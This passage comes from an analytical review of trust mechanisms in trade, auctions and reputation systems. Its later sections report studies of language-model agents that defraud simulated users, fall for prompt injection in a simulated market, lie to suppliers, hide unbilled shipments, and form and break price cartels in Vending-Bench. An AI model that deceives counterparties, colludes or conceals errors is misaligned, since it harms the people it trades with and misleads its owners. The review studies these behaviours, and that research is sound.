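2. The importer's bank assesses the importer's finances. If it is satisfied, it promises to pay on receiving certain documents, such as an invoice, an insurance certificate and a bill of lading. The exporter's bank forwards this promise to the exporter.
3. The exporter hands the crate to a carrier, which issues the bill of lading.
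4. The exporter presents the documents to its own bank, which pays if they match the letter of credit.
5. The exporter's bank sends the documents to the importer's bank and recovers its money.
6. The importer pays its bank, receives the documents and uses the bill of lading to claim the crate at the port.

The two companies now have to trust the banks and the carrier instead of each other. The banks check only the documents, so an exporter with convincing papers could still be paid after shipping scrap metal.

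### Auditing a procedure before anyone uses it

Bons, Lee and Nguyen (2012), in *Generating Procedural Controls to Facilitate Trade*, distinguish "doing" tasks, such as shipping a crate, from "control" tasks, such as certifying that the crate is on board. They call a procedure trustworthy if it has enough controls to limit the risk that one party exploits another. To check this, Lee and colleagues adapted six rules from the auditing of single companies:

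- After one party performs a task, a different and unconnected party must confirm it in a document.
- The party that performed the task must also receive that document.
- If a party's next step depends on a task it could not observe, it must first receive and check a third party's document about that task.
- Anyone who collects goods or money must first prove their identity.
- The recipient must certify the condition of the goods at the moment of the handover.
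- If an intermediary carries the goods, whoever hired it must get a report from both the intermediary and the recipient.

Their program, InterProcs, applies such rules automatically. A designer draws each party's part of the procedure as a Petri net, a diagram that shows which tasks must precede others, and marks where documents and goods change hands. The program turns each rule into a description of its violation, such as "nobody unconnected to the exporter confirms the shipment", and searches the diagrams for a match. It issues a warning if the inspection agency that certifies the gearboxes belongs to the exporter.

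Lee and colleagues tried the program on two cases. In one, a shipper had issued its own delivery order. This showed that the shipper had instructed the carrier, but it did not entitle the buyer to the goods, and someone else claimed them. The program found no proper document for transferring ownership. In the other, the shipper had forged a bill of lading and a certificate of origin and faxed them. The program warned that the procedure had no safeguards for faxed messages.

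The test covered just two cases, and Lee and colleagues present their rules only as a starting point. The program also relies on the designer to specify which companies are connected. If an exporter secretly bribes an independent inspector, the diagram looks the same as in an honest sale.

### How much protection do letters of credit give?

Mann (2000), in *The Role of Letters of Credit in Payment Transactions*, argues that exporters who use letters of credit often lack a right to payment from the bank because their documents do not match the letter. The usual explanation for letters of credit is that they give the exporter this right, from a reliable bank. Mann examined 500 transactions at five banks in the United States and found that the documents matched in only 27%. In the rest, payment depended on the buyer's willingness to overlook the defects. Buyers did so in all but one case and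 paid in full.

Mann concludes that a letter of credit is valuable mainly as a signal. By issuing one, the bank shows the exporter that the buyer is unlikely to withhold payment without good reason. Katz objects that a reference on the bank's ordinary stationery could provide the same information more cheaply. He also calculates that reputation alone would make a bank honour a $1 million letter of credit only if the bank expected at least $1 million in future profits, above a normal return, from keeping its good name. Mann puts the total fees for a letter of that size at about $2,500. Even if all of that were extra profit, the bank would need to expect 400 more such letters. The bank's legal liability therefore probably matters too, even if exporters rarely need to rely on it.

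Mann's figures show how traders deal with faulty paperwork, but not how much fraud the procedure prevents. An exporter who shipped scrap metal with perfectly forged documents would be among the 27%. Default rates don't measure fraud either, because a default means that a bank's customer failed to pay, not that an exporter cheated. Global Trade Review's *Distribution a “necessity” as capital charges creep up* reports default rates below 0.3% overall in the International Chamber of Commerce's register of trade finance.

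### Who checks the checker?

The banks, the carrier and the inspection agency are trusted third parties, bodies outside the deal that both sides rely on. Falcone and Firozabadi report that Rea, a speaker at the Minneapolis workshop, described two roles for them. In the environmental role, the third party vets everyone who wants to join a market. In the transactional role, it helps the parties to a particular deal judge each other, or arranges the deal so that they need little trust. *Toward a Generic Model of Trust for Electronic Commerce* (Tan and Thoen, 2000) likewise divides trust in a transaction into trust in the other party and trust in the controls, so a buyer that distrusts a seller may still trade if it trusts the bank.

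But somebody then has to check the bank. At the same workshop, Ganzaroli, Lee and Firozabadi argued that every control needs a higher control to check it, and that this chain of controls ends only where the parties trust someone or the remaining risk is negligible.

Repeated inspections can make the risk from false certificates negligible. Suppose one car certificate in ten is false and each false certificate costs a buyer $2,000, an average loss of $200 per car. A second inspection costs $50 and catches nine out of ten false certificates, so it reduces the average loss by $180. A third inspection at the same price would reduce it by only another $18, so the buyer should stop at two. This works only if the inspectors make their mistakes independently. If a seller can bribe both of them, the second inspection may save nothing.

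In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) explains why clever rules do not eliminate cheating. In an equilibrium, no player gains by switching to another move that the rules allow, but a player may still gain by breaking the rules. Someone therefore has to make illegal moves unattractive.

Hurwicz thinks the regress can end in several ways. Some rules can be enforced without a human guard, for example by a device at a car park exit that slashes the tyres of anyone who drives out the wrong way. Some societies also have people he calls "intervenors", who have the power and integrity to stop lower-level guardians from abusing their positions. He adds that elections can help even without such people.

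Mechanical enforcement is especially attractive for artificial agents, because a payment program can withhold money until it receives a signed bill of lading. But the program cannot verify that the carrier signed honestly, and its owner must trust whoever wrote it. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, warns more generally that those who guard trust hold positions of trust themselves, so adding guardians also adds opportunities for abuse. For example, if a market responds to false inspections by licensing its inspectors, a corrupt official can sell licences.

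### Auctions that reward honest bids

Another approach is to choose rules under which agents gain nothing by lying. In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a buyer's agent values a car at $9,000 and the highest rival bid is $7,000. If the agent bids $9,000, it wins, pays $7,000 and gains $2,000.

Any bid above $7,000 wins the car at the same price, and any lower bid loses it. Bidding $11,000 instead of the car's true value to the agent, $9,000, would change the result only if a rival had bid between those amounts, and the agent would then pay more than the car is worth to it. Bidding its true value is therefore the agent's best strategy whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by modelling their minds.

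This protects the auction against false bids from buyers but not against a dishonest seller. The seller can enter a shill bid, which is a bid under a false name meant to raise the price. A shill bid of $8,500 would make the buyer in the example pay $8,500 instead of $7,000. The seller has to guess how much the buyer bid, and if it guesses too high, it may end up with its own car. An auctioneer who can see the sealed bids can place a shill bid without that risk, so bidders need to trust the auctioneer or someone who checks the auctioneer.

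### How two names beat the auction

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price rule to several goods. It gives the goods to the bidders who together value them most, and charges each winner the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others receive. If every bidder uses only one name, honest bidding is again the best strategy. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) showed that a bidder with two names can cheat.

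Suppose bidder A values a gearbox and a clutch at $600 each. Bidder B wants only the pair and values it at $800. If A bids honestly under one name, it wins both parts. Without A, B would have won the pair, worth $800 to it, but now it gets nothing, so A pays $800.

A could instead bid 6 for the gearbox under one name and 6 for the clutch under another. Both names win, because their bids total 12 and B bid only 8 for the pair. Without the first name, B would have won the pair, and the other bidders would have received a value of 8. With it, they receive 6, the second name's value for the clutch, so the first name pays the difference of 2. The second name also pays 2, so A gets both parts for 4 instead of 8.

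In this case the seller loses 4, but the parts still go to the bidder who values them most. False names can also send the parts to a bidder who values them less. If A valued each part at only 3, it could use two names and bid 8 for one part under each. It would win both parts and pay nothing, because removing either one of the names would leave the total value to the other bidders at 8. This is risky if A does not know B's bid. If B had bid 15, each name would have to pay 7, and A would pay 14 for parts it values at 6.

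A better payment rule cannot fully solve the problem. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for several goods can always give them to those who value them most and also make honest bidding under a single name the best strategy. With the same numbers, their proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose A wants only the gearbox, C wants only the clutch, each values its part at 6, and B offers 8 for the pair. A and C should win. A would also win with any bid slightly above 2, and the auction could not charge it more than that bid. If an honest bid of 6 cost A more, A would gain by underbidding. A therefore pays at most about 2, and so does C.
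2. Suppose C is not interested, and A values both parts at 6 each. A can pose as two bidders and pay at most about 4. To remove this temptation, the auction must charge A no more than that when it uses one name.
3. Suppose A values each part at only 3. B should win, because 8 is more than 6. But A can claim to value each part at 6, win both for about 4 and gain about 2. Honest bidding is therefore not A's best strategy.

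The VCG mechanism is safe from false names if a bidder adds less to the total value of the sale when more bidders are already present. The example breaks this condition because A's bid for the clutch adds nothing when B is the only other bidder, but adds 4 once A's bid for the gearbox is also present. The condition holds for identical goods if each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

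*False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (2010) lists auctions designed to resist false names in several kinds of sale. The simplest defence is to sell the gearbox and the clutch only as a pair, in an ordinary second-price auction, where using extra names can only raise the price a bidder pays. But if one bidder wanted only the gearbox and another only the clutch, each valuing that part at 7, and a third valued the pair at 12, the third would win the pair even though the parts were worth 14 in total to the other two.

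### Buying, ruining and shedding a reputation

Reputation systems let buyers punish cheating after a sale. Take Staab and Caminada's score for consultants, which is (*G* + 1) / (*G* + *B* + 2) for *G* good reports and *B* bad ones. A dishonest seller can manipulate it in at least four ways:

| Fraud | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| False praise | A seller with 2 good and 6 bad reports adds 20 invented good ones | Its score rises from 0.30 to 0.77 |
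| False complaints | A seller adds 10 invented complaints to a rival's 8 good and 2 bad reports | The rival's score falls from 0.75 to 0.41 |
| Many identities | A seller with 20 good and 10 bad reports had made its honest and dishonest sales under separate names | One name scores 0.95 and the other 0.08, instead of 0.66 for both |
| Return under a new name | A seller with 2 good and 6 bad reports opens a new account | Its score rises from 0.30 to 0.50 |

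A market can make false reports more expensive by accepting reports only after a completed sale and charging commission on that sale. At 5%, 20 sham sales of a $14,000 car would cost $14,000 in commission, but 20 sham sales of a $20 part only $20. The market should give more weight to reports on expensive sales. Otherwise, a seller could build a reputation with cheap parts and then cheat on a car.

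A market can discourage sellers from returning under new names by giving newcomers a low score. If the score were *G* / (*G* + *B* + 2), a new account would start at 0, below the 0.20 of the seller with 2 good and 6 bad reports. The drawback is that honest newcomers would also start at 0.

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes a field experiment that measured how much an established seller's name is worth. A vintage postcard dealer, who had 2,000 positive comments and one negative according to Harvard Magazine, sold matched lots under his usual name and under new names that buyers could not connect with him. The first stage used 200 matched pairs, according to the University of Michigan's *Reputation valuable for eBay sellers*. Buyers were willing to pay more to the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

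If that difference held for a seller with sales of $100,000 a year, and rebuilding a reputation took a year, switching to a new name would cost the seller about $8,100, so one fraud worth $10,000 would still be profitable. In a second experiment, one or two negative comments made no difference to what buyers would pay a new seller. Resnick and colleagues studied only one dealer's postcards, but their results suggest that reputation restrains established sellers more than new ones.

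### Writing duties down for programs

A designer can also state each agent's duties in a form that programs can check. In an electronic institution, agents communicate through software that blocks any message the rules do not allow at that point. One early example, modelled on a Spanish fish market, ran auctions this way. Organisation languages such as Moise, which JaCaMo uses for its organisation layer, describe roles and the goals that an agent in each role must or may pursue.

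In the car market, a rule might require any agent in the inspector role to file a report within three days of an inspection, and suspend the agent's licence if it does not. The designer can either make a rule impossible to break or punish agents that break it. Software can block a sale that has no inspection report, but it cannot block a false report, because it has no independent information about the gearbox. A rule against false reports therefore needs a sanction and someone to detect violations.

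Bons and colleagues propose using such explicit duties to design better trade procedures. They reduce a procedure to what each party must do, then use model checking, an automated search through every possible course of events, to find where the procedure needs another control. Controls cost money, so a designer should not add one for every conceivable fraud. Bons and colleagues cite studies in which trade procedures cost 2% to 10% of the value of the goods.

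### Identity, payment and liability for commercial agents

Recent proposals for agents that shop on a person's behalf apply several of these ideas. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, has agents sign their requests cryptographically so that a shop can tell a recognised agent from an unknown program. This makes it harder to impersonate another agent. The protocol would prevent owners from placing false-name bids, posting sham praise or rejoining under a new name only if each owner could register just one identity or the market could link all of an owner's identities.

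Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user sign a mandate, a tamper-evident record of what the agent may buy and on what conditions. If an agent authorised to spend up to $500 on a gearbox tries to pay $900, the mandate provides evidence that it exceeded its authority. A mandate works like a document in a letter of credit, and it too can be valid even if the gearbox does not work.

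Liability rules determine who pays when these controls fail. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injury, property damage and data loss caused by defects, but not for purely financial losses. A buyer whose agent overpaid because of a shill bid or a false reputation would have to rely on other law, such as contract or fraud law, and would first have to find the person behind the false name.

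## Do language-model agents deceive and defraud one another?

Designers of payment mandates and signed identities assume that some commercial agents will cheat. Since 2025, researchers have tested this assumption with language-model agents. In some experiments, researchers tell the agents to defraud others. In other experiments, they write false claims themselves and see which agents believe them. Experiments that give agents only a goal, such as making money, reveal the most about the agents' own tendencies, because nobody has asked the agents to deceive.

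### Fraud on request

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated a social media platform with 110 agents. Ten were fraudsters told to deceive as many users as possible into transferring money. The other 100 were ordinary users with varied ages and personalities, all running on Qwen-2.5-32B, a mid-sized model. The fraudsters started with posts based on 28 common types of scam, including sham investments, fake prizes and invented debts. A typical scam began with a public post, moved to a private conversation that built trust, and ended with a request for money. The fraudsters could also message one another privately.

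Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41 of the 100 users, compared with 17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4 for GPT-4o. Claude was at least as persuasive in private, where 64% of its conversations ended in a transfer, compared with 60% of DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1 defrauded more users because its agents were so active in public. They wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o's agents, and the platform's recommendation system favoured posts with recent activity. Almost none of the models refused to take part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 0.3% of the time, and only Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing. All these models are now several generations old.

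Teamwork made the fraud much more effective. When Ren and colleagues blocked private communication between the fraudsters, DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 17 users instead of 41. They also tested three defences against fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3, which defrauded 15 users when there was no defence:

- Warning labels on fraudulent posts and in private chats reduced the number of victims to 10.
- A monitoring program that scored agents' public behaviour and removed the riskiest ones reduced it to 3. It found about three-quarters of the fraudsters and never removed an innocent user.
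- Telling all ordinary users to warn one another about scams reduced it to 2, and telling half of them worked almost as well.

The effect of the warning labels may be mostly chance. Different parts of the paper report 11, 12 and 15 victims for the same two models without any defence, so a fall from 15 to 10 is not much larger than the ordinary variation. The other two defences had effects well outside that range. With warnings, DeepSeek-V3 also succeeded in 50% of its private conversations, up from 45.8%, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that it adapted to the warnings. But ten victims at a 50% success rate implies only about 20 conversations, so one more success could account for the rise.

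Their evidence that long conversations wear down a target also has another possible explanation. A longer conversation gives a fraudster more chances, so the success rate would rise even if the target stayed equally cautious throughout. DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 10.8% with a limit of 5 rounds to 37.3% with 20 and 60.2% with 40. A constant 2.3% chance of success in each round would produce almost the same rates (11%, 37% and 61%).

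DeepSeek-V3 defrauded far fewer users when they ran on more capable models. It defrauded 11 users that ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, 4 that ran on a larger Qwen model, and 1 that ran on DeepSeek-V3. The share of users defrauded also fell when fraudsters made up less of the population, partly because the same number of fraudsters was spread across more users. Ten fraudsters defrauded 12 of 100 users (12%), 15 of 200 (7.5%) and 7 of 500 (1.4%), so the number of victims fell only in the largest group.

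Hidden-role games also require some players to deceive. In Among Us, an impostor must persuade the other players that it is one of them. In their paper *Among Us* (2025), Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had 18 models play a text version of the game. They found that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. The users in the fraud simulation had an easier task than these players, because they could protect themselves by refusing to pay, without working out who was lying.

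### False claims in a simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied how deception affects buyers' agents. In their simulated market, built at Microsoft, customers' agents look for a restaurant or a building contractor, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The researchers put deceptive text into one business's description and counted how many of three possible payments that business received. They ran each experiment five times and compared the results with those for an honest description.

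Some of the deceptive descriptions used methods that also work on people, such as invented awards and customer reviews, and false reports of food poisoning at competing restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction from the system's operator. One example was an instruction that customers' agents must always choose the restaurant being described.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all attempts at manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though an aggressive prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Invented awards and reviews also persuaded the two small models. The experiment measures how gullible agents are, but it does not show whether a business's agent would invent an award by itself.

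Bansal and colleagues also found that when three businesses made offers, customers' agents took the first one they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. This habit could help liars. The buyer keeps believing the seller by default, as in Levine's truth-default theory, because it stops searching before a second offer can contradict the first.

### A year of running a vending machine

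The best evidence about deception that agents were not asked to commit comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* scores an agent by its bank balance after it has run a simulated vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of which are adversarial. In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

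Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three models from autumn 2026. Each ran a vending business alone six times, and all three competed in four Arena games. All three lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it had paid the lower amounts, such as $0.95 for a can of Coca-Cola that had cost about $1.20. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The second supplier matched the invented price.

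Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up. This test is a practical substitute for looking up an agent's beliefs. The written reasoning is stronger evidence, since a model can overlook a figure in the text. For the invented price list, the reasoning shows Opus 5.5 calculating the numbers.

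The agents also took advantage of suppliers' mistakes. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it was never charged for. Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments and wrote in its notes that its policy should be to hide them. This resembles how a corrupt act becomes routine in an organisation, except that here a single agent set the routine for itself to follow later.

The models' results give no sign that lying is necessary for success:

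| Model | Average balance after a year | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None seen |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None seen |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

The most profitable model did not lie to suppliers, and the least profitable one did. However, these models differ in much more than honesty, so a researcher would have to run the same model with and without a ban on lying to find out how lying affects profit. The leaderboard also gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5, which is more than the gap between it and Opus 5.5. Andon Labs describes examples of lies but does not give the share of messages that were lies, so the table cannot show which model lied most often.

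### Price-fixing and betrayal

Agents in the Arena deceive rivals as well as suppliers. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a July 2026 contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Each agent knew that its rivals were AI models, but not which was which, because they used human pseudonyms. The agents could report problems to "management", which always sent the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

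All three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody should sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol then cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it. When Opus later matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus.

The payoffs explain why such agreements break down. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest. At a common price of $2.15, each of the three agents sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50. An agent that alone charges $2.14 sells all 90 and earns $57.60, so it gains $38.10 a day until the others respond. If they match its price, each agent earns $19.20, which is only 30 cents a day less than at the agreed price. The first to cut its price loses more than that only if the others undercut it. If Sol already planned to cut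 its price when it proposed the agreement, it lied, but if it decided afterwards, it broke a promise without lying. Either way, the betrayal slightly benefited customers, whom the agreement would have harmed.

Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. But an agent that joins more truces has more chances to break one, and Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but it later proposed similar schemes.

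Newer models do not consistently behave better or worse than older ones. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels, showed none of the deception the company had seen in earlier models, and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 again invented competing quotes, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time but still lied to suppliers, so a model's refusal of one kind of misconduct is poor evidence that it will refuse another.

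The same applies to general measures of honesty. Five days before reports of Opus 5's conduct in the Arena, its developer Anthropic announced that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models, according to TechFeed. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be honest in most situations and still deceive when it competes for money.

### Announcements and private plans

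*When Agents Lie* provides more systematic evidence of how much deception depends on the situation. It tested three leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick, over ten rounds of six games. Agents publicly announced what they would do, wrote a private plan and then acted. The same model could be completely honest in one game and act against nearly all its announcements in another. Deception also varied between negotiation studies. Buyers in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* rarely lied, while the grocery bargainers studied by Miceli-Barone and colleagues often misled each other.

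The diner's dilemma was one of the games that produced the most deception. In it, people split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Suppose five people each choose between a $10 meal they value at $12 and a $20 meal they value at $15. Ordering the expensive meal adds $3 to a diner's enjoyment but only $2 to that diner's share of the bill. If everyone orders it, each pays $20 for a meal they value at $15. A diner therefore gains by promising to order the cheap meal, so that others do the same, and then ordering the expensive one.

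In this game and in El Farol, where people want to visit a bar only if it is not too crowded, GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick had already written in their private plans that they would break their announcements in more than 96% of the cases where they did so. Broken announcements in these two games were therefore very rarely changes of mind, a possibility that the survival game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* left open.

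When different models played together, some treated announcements as commitments and others as cheap talk. The trusting models earned up to 5 points less. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Game theory predicts that a target will learn to discount messages from a player that keeps breaking its word. The lasting gap therefore suggests that the trusting models learned little from being misled. They resemble the receivers in Crawford's model who take messages literally.

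### When people delegate the cheating

People can get an agent to cheat without explicitly asking it to. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to reported die rolls, so participants could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they delegated the task by writing explicit rules for a program, and between 12% and 16% when they only chose a goal between accuracy and profit.

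People who would not instruct a machine to "report a six every time" were thus often willing to ask it for profit and let it choose the method. In terms of the fraud triangle, a vague goal makes the fraud easier to rationalise. The Vending-Bench agents received a goal of this kind and some lied to suppliers, so an owner could profit from the lies without having asked for them.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for either language models or other people. The models were far more likely than the human agents to obey an instruction to cheat fully. Explicit prohibitions that named the task reduced this obedience but usually did not eliminate it. The danger here is that an agent follows its principal's wishes too readily, at someone else's expense, whereas economists normally worry that it will neglect them.

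People's willingness to use deceptive agents also depends on experience. Johnathan Mell and colleagues found that a bad negotiating experience could make people more willing to endorse deceptive tactics. *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* surveyed Americans' attitudes towards deceptive AI at work, so it cannot show what people would do if they could profit from deception.

### Are the agents playing a part?

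A critic might say that these agents are acting rather than deceiving anyone. Models learn from text that often depicts ruthless traders, and a model that has to win a business game may treat bluffing as part of it, as poker players do. The objection is strongest for the simulated fraudsters, because Ren and colleagues gave them that role. It is weaker for the vending machine agents, whose only task was to make money, but even they may have suspected they were in a simulation, where an invented quote would harm nobody.

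Comparing an agent's private plans with its public announcements rules out slips and changes of mind, but it does not fully answer the critic, since an actor can also plan a lie. A better test is to change something that would matter to a real deceiver and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The agents in *AI-LieDar* were more truthful when they had no reason to lie, and most of the sellers tested by Zaman and colleagues misled buyers more when the product was worse. An agent reciting a dishonest salesperson's lines would have less reason to respond this way. However, telling those sellers to be honest was enough to stop their deception.

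A more direct experiment would run the same business twice, once with suppliers the agent believes are simulated and once with suppliers it believes are real. If the agent lied only in the first case, the critic would be largely right about its tendencies. But an invented quote would cost a real supplier the same amount whatever the agent believed.

Evidence from agents in real use could also settle the matter, but there is very little of it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the company's monitoring of seven real vending machines, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, for misconduct such as deception and scamming customers. The customers were people, so this monitoring provides little evidence about fraud between agents. There seem to be no well-documented cases of one deployed agent defrauding another. This is only weak evidence that such fraud is rare,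 because agents have only recently begun to trade with one another and, as with corporate fraud, cases can go undetected.

### Which predictions hold?

As predicted, agents generally deceive more when they have more to gain. Removing the motive to deceive makes them more truthful, and the same model can be honest in one game and deceptive in another. But incentives alone do not determine the outcome, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol faced the same suppliers with the same goal, and only Sol lied. Neither game theory nor the BDI models explain this difference, which presumably comes from training. The difference better fits Hurkens and Kartik's idea that some people never lie and others lie whenever they prefer the result of lying.

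No one has tested whether a better model of other minds makes an agent deceive more often. In the social media simulation, more capable models generally defrauded more users, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet defrauded 17 when it could reason before acting and 10 when it could not. This fits Sarkadi's suggestion that an agent's communicative skill may depend partly on its computing resources. But the researchers had told the fraudsters to cheat, so the results measure their success at fraud rather than their willingness to commit it. The researchers also did not compare them with honest persuaders, which might benefit just as much from extra reasoning. Theory of mind is also difficult to measure because, as Mirsky and colleagues point out, language models' performance on tests of it depends on how researchers phrase the task.

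The evidence better supports the related prediction that a deceiver's success depends on its ability relative to the target's. DeepSeek-V3 defrauded weaker models but almost never succeeded against copies of itself. This is consistent with Sarkadi's arms race in theory of mind, although the experiment varied the models' general ability rather than their order of reasoning.

No experiment described here properly tests whether dishonest peers make honest agents dishonest. Cooperation between fraudsters more than doubled the number of victims, but the fraudsters were all dishonest from the start. In the Arena, Opus matched Sol's lower price after Sol broke their agreement, but this is a single episode and looks more like retaliation than a change of attitude. A proper test would place different numbers of dishonest agents among honest ones and count how many honest ones begin to cheat, as Davis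 and Pesch did with simulated employees.

Monitoring reduces fraud, but not necessarily because agents expect to be punished. The monitor in the social media simulation removed fraudsters from the platform, which would reduce fraud even if the threat of removal deterred no one. The Arena cannot show deterrence either, because management never punished anyone and there was no comparison group with stricter management. The success of the users' warnings supports the conclusion of Sarkadi and colleagues that a society can police deception without a central authority. But in their model, investigating lowered an agent's payoff, so investigators could lose out to agents that did not investigate. Ren and colleagues instructed users to warn others, so it is still unknown whether agents with their own interests would choose to do so.
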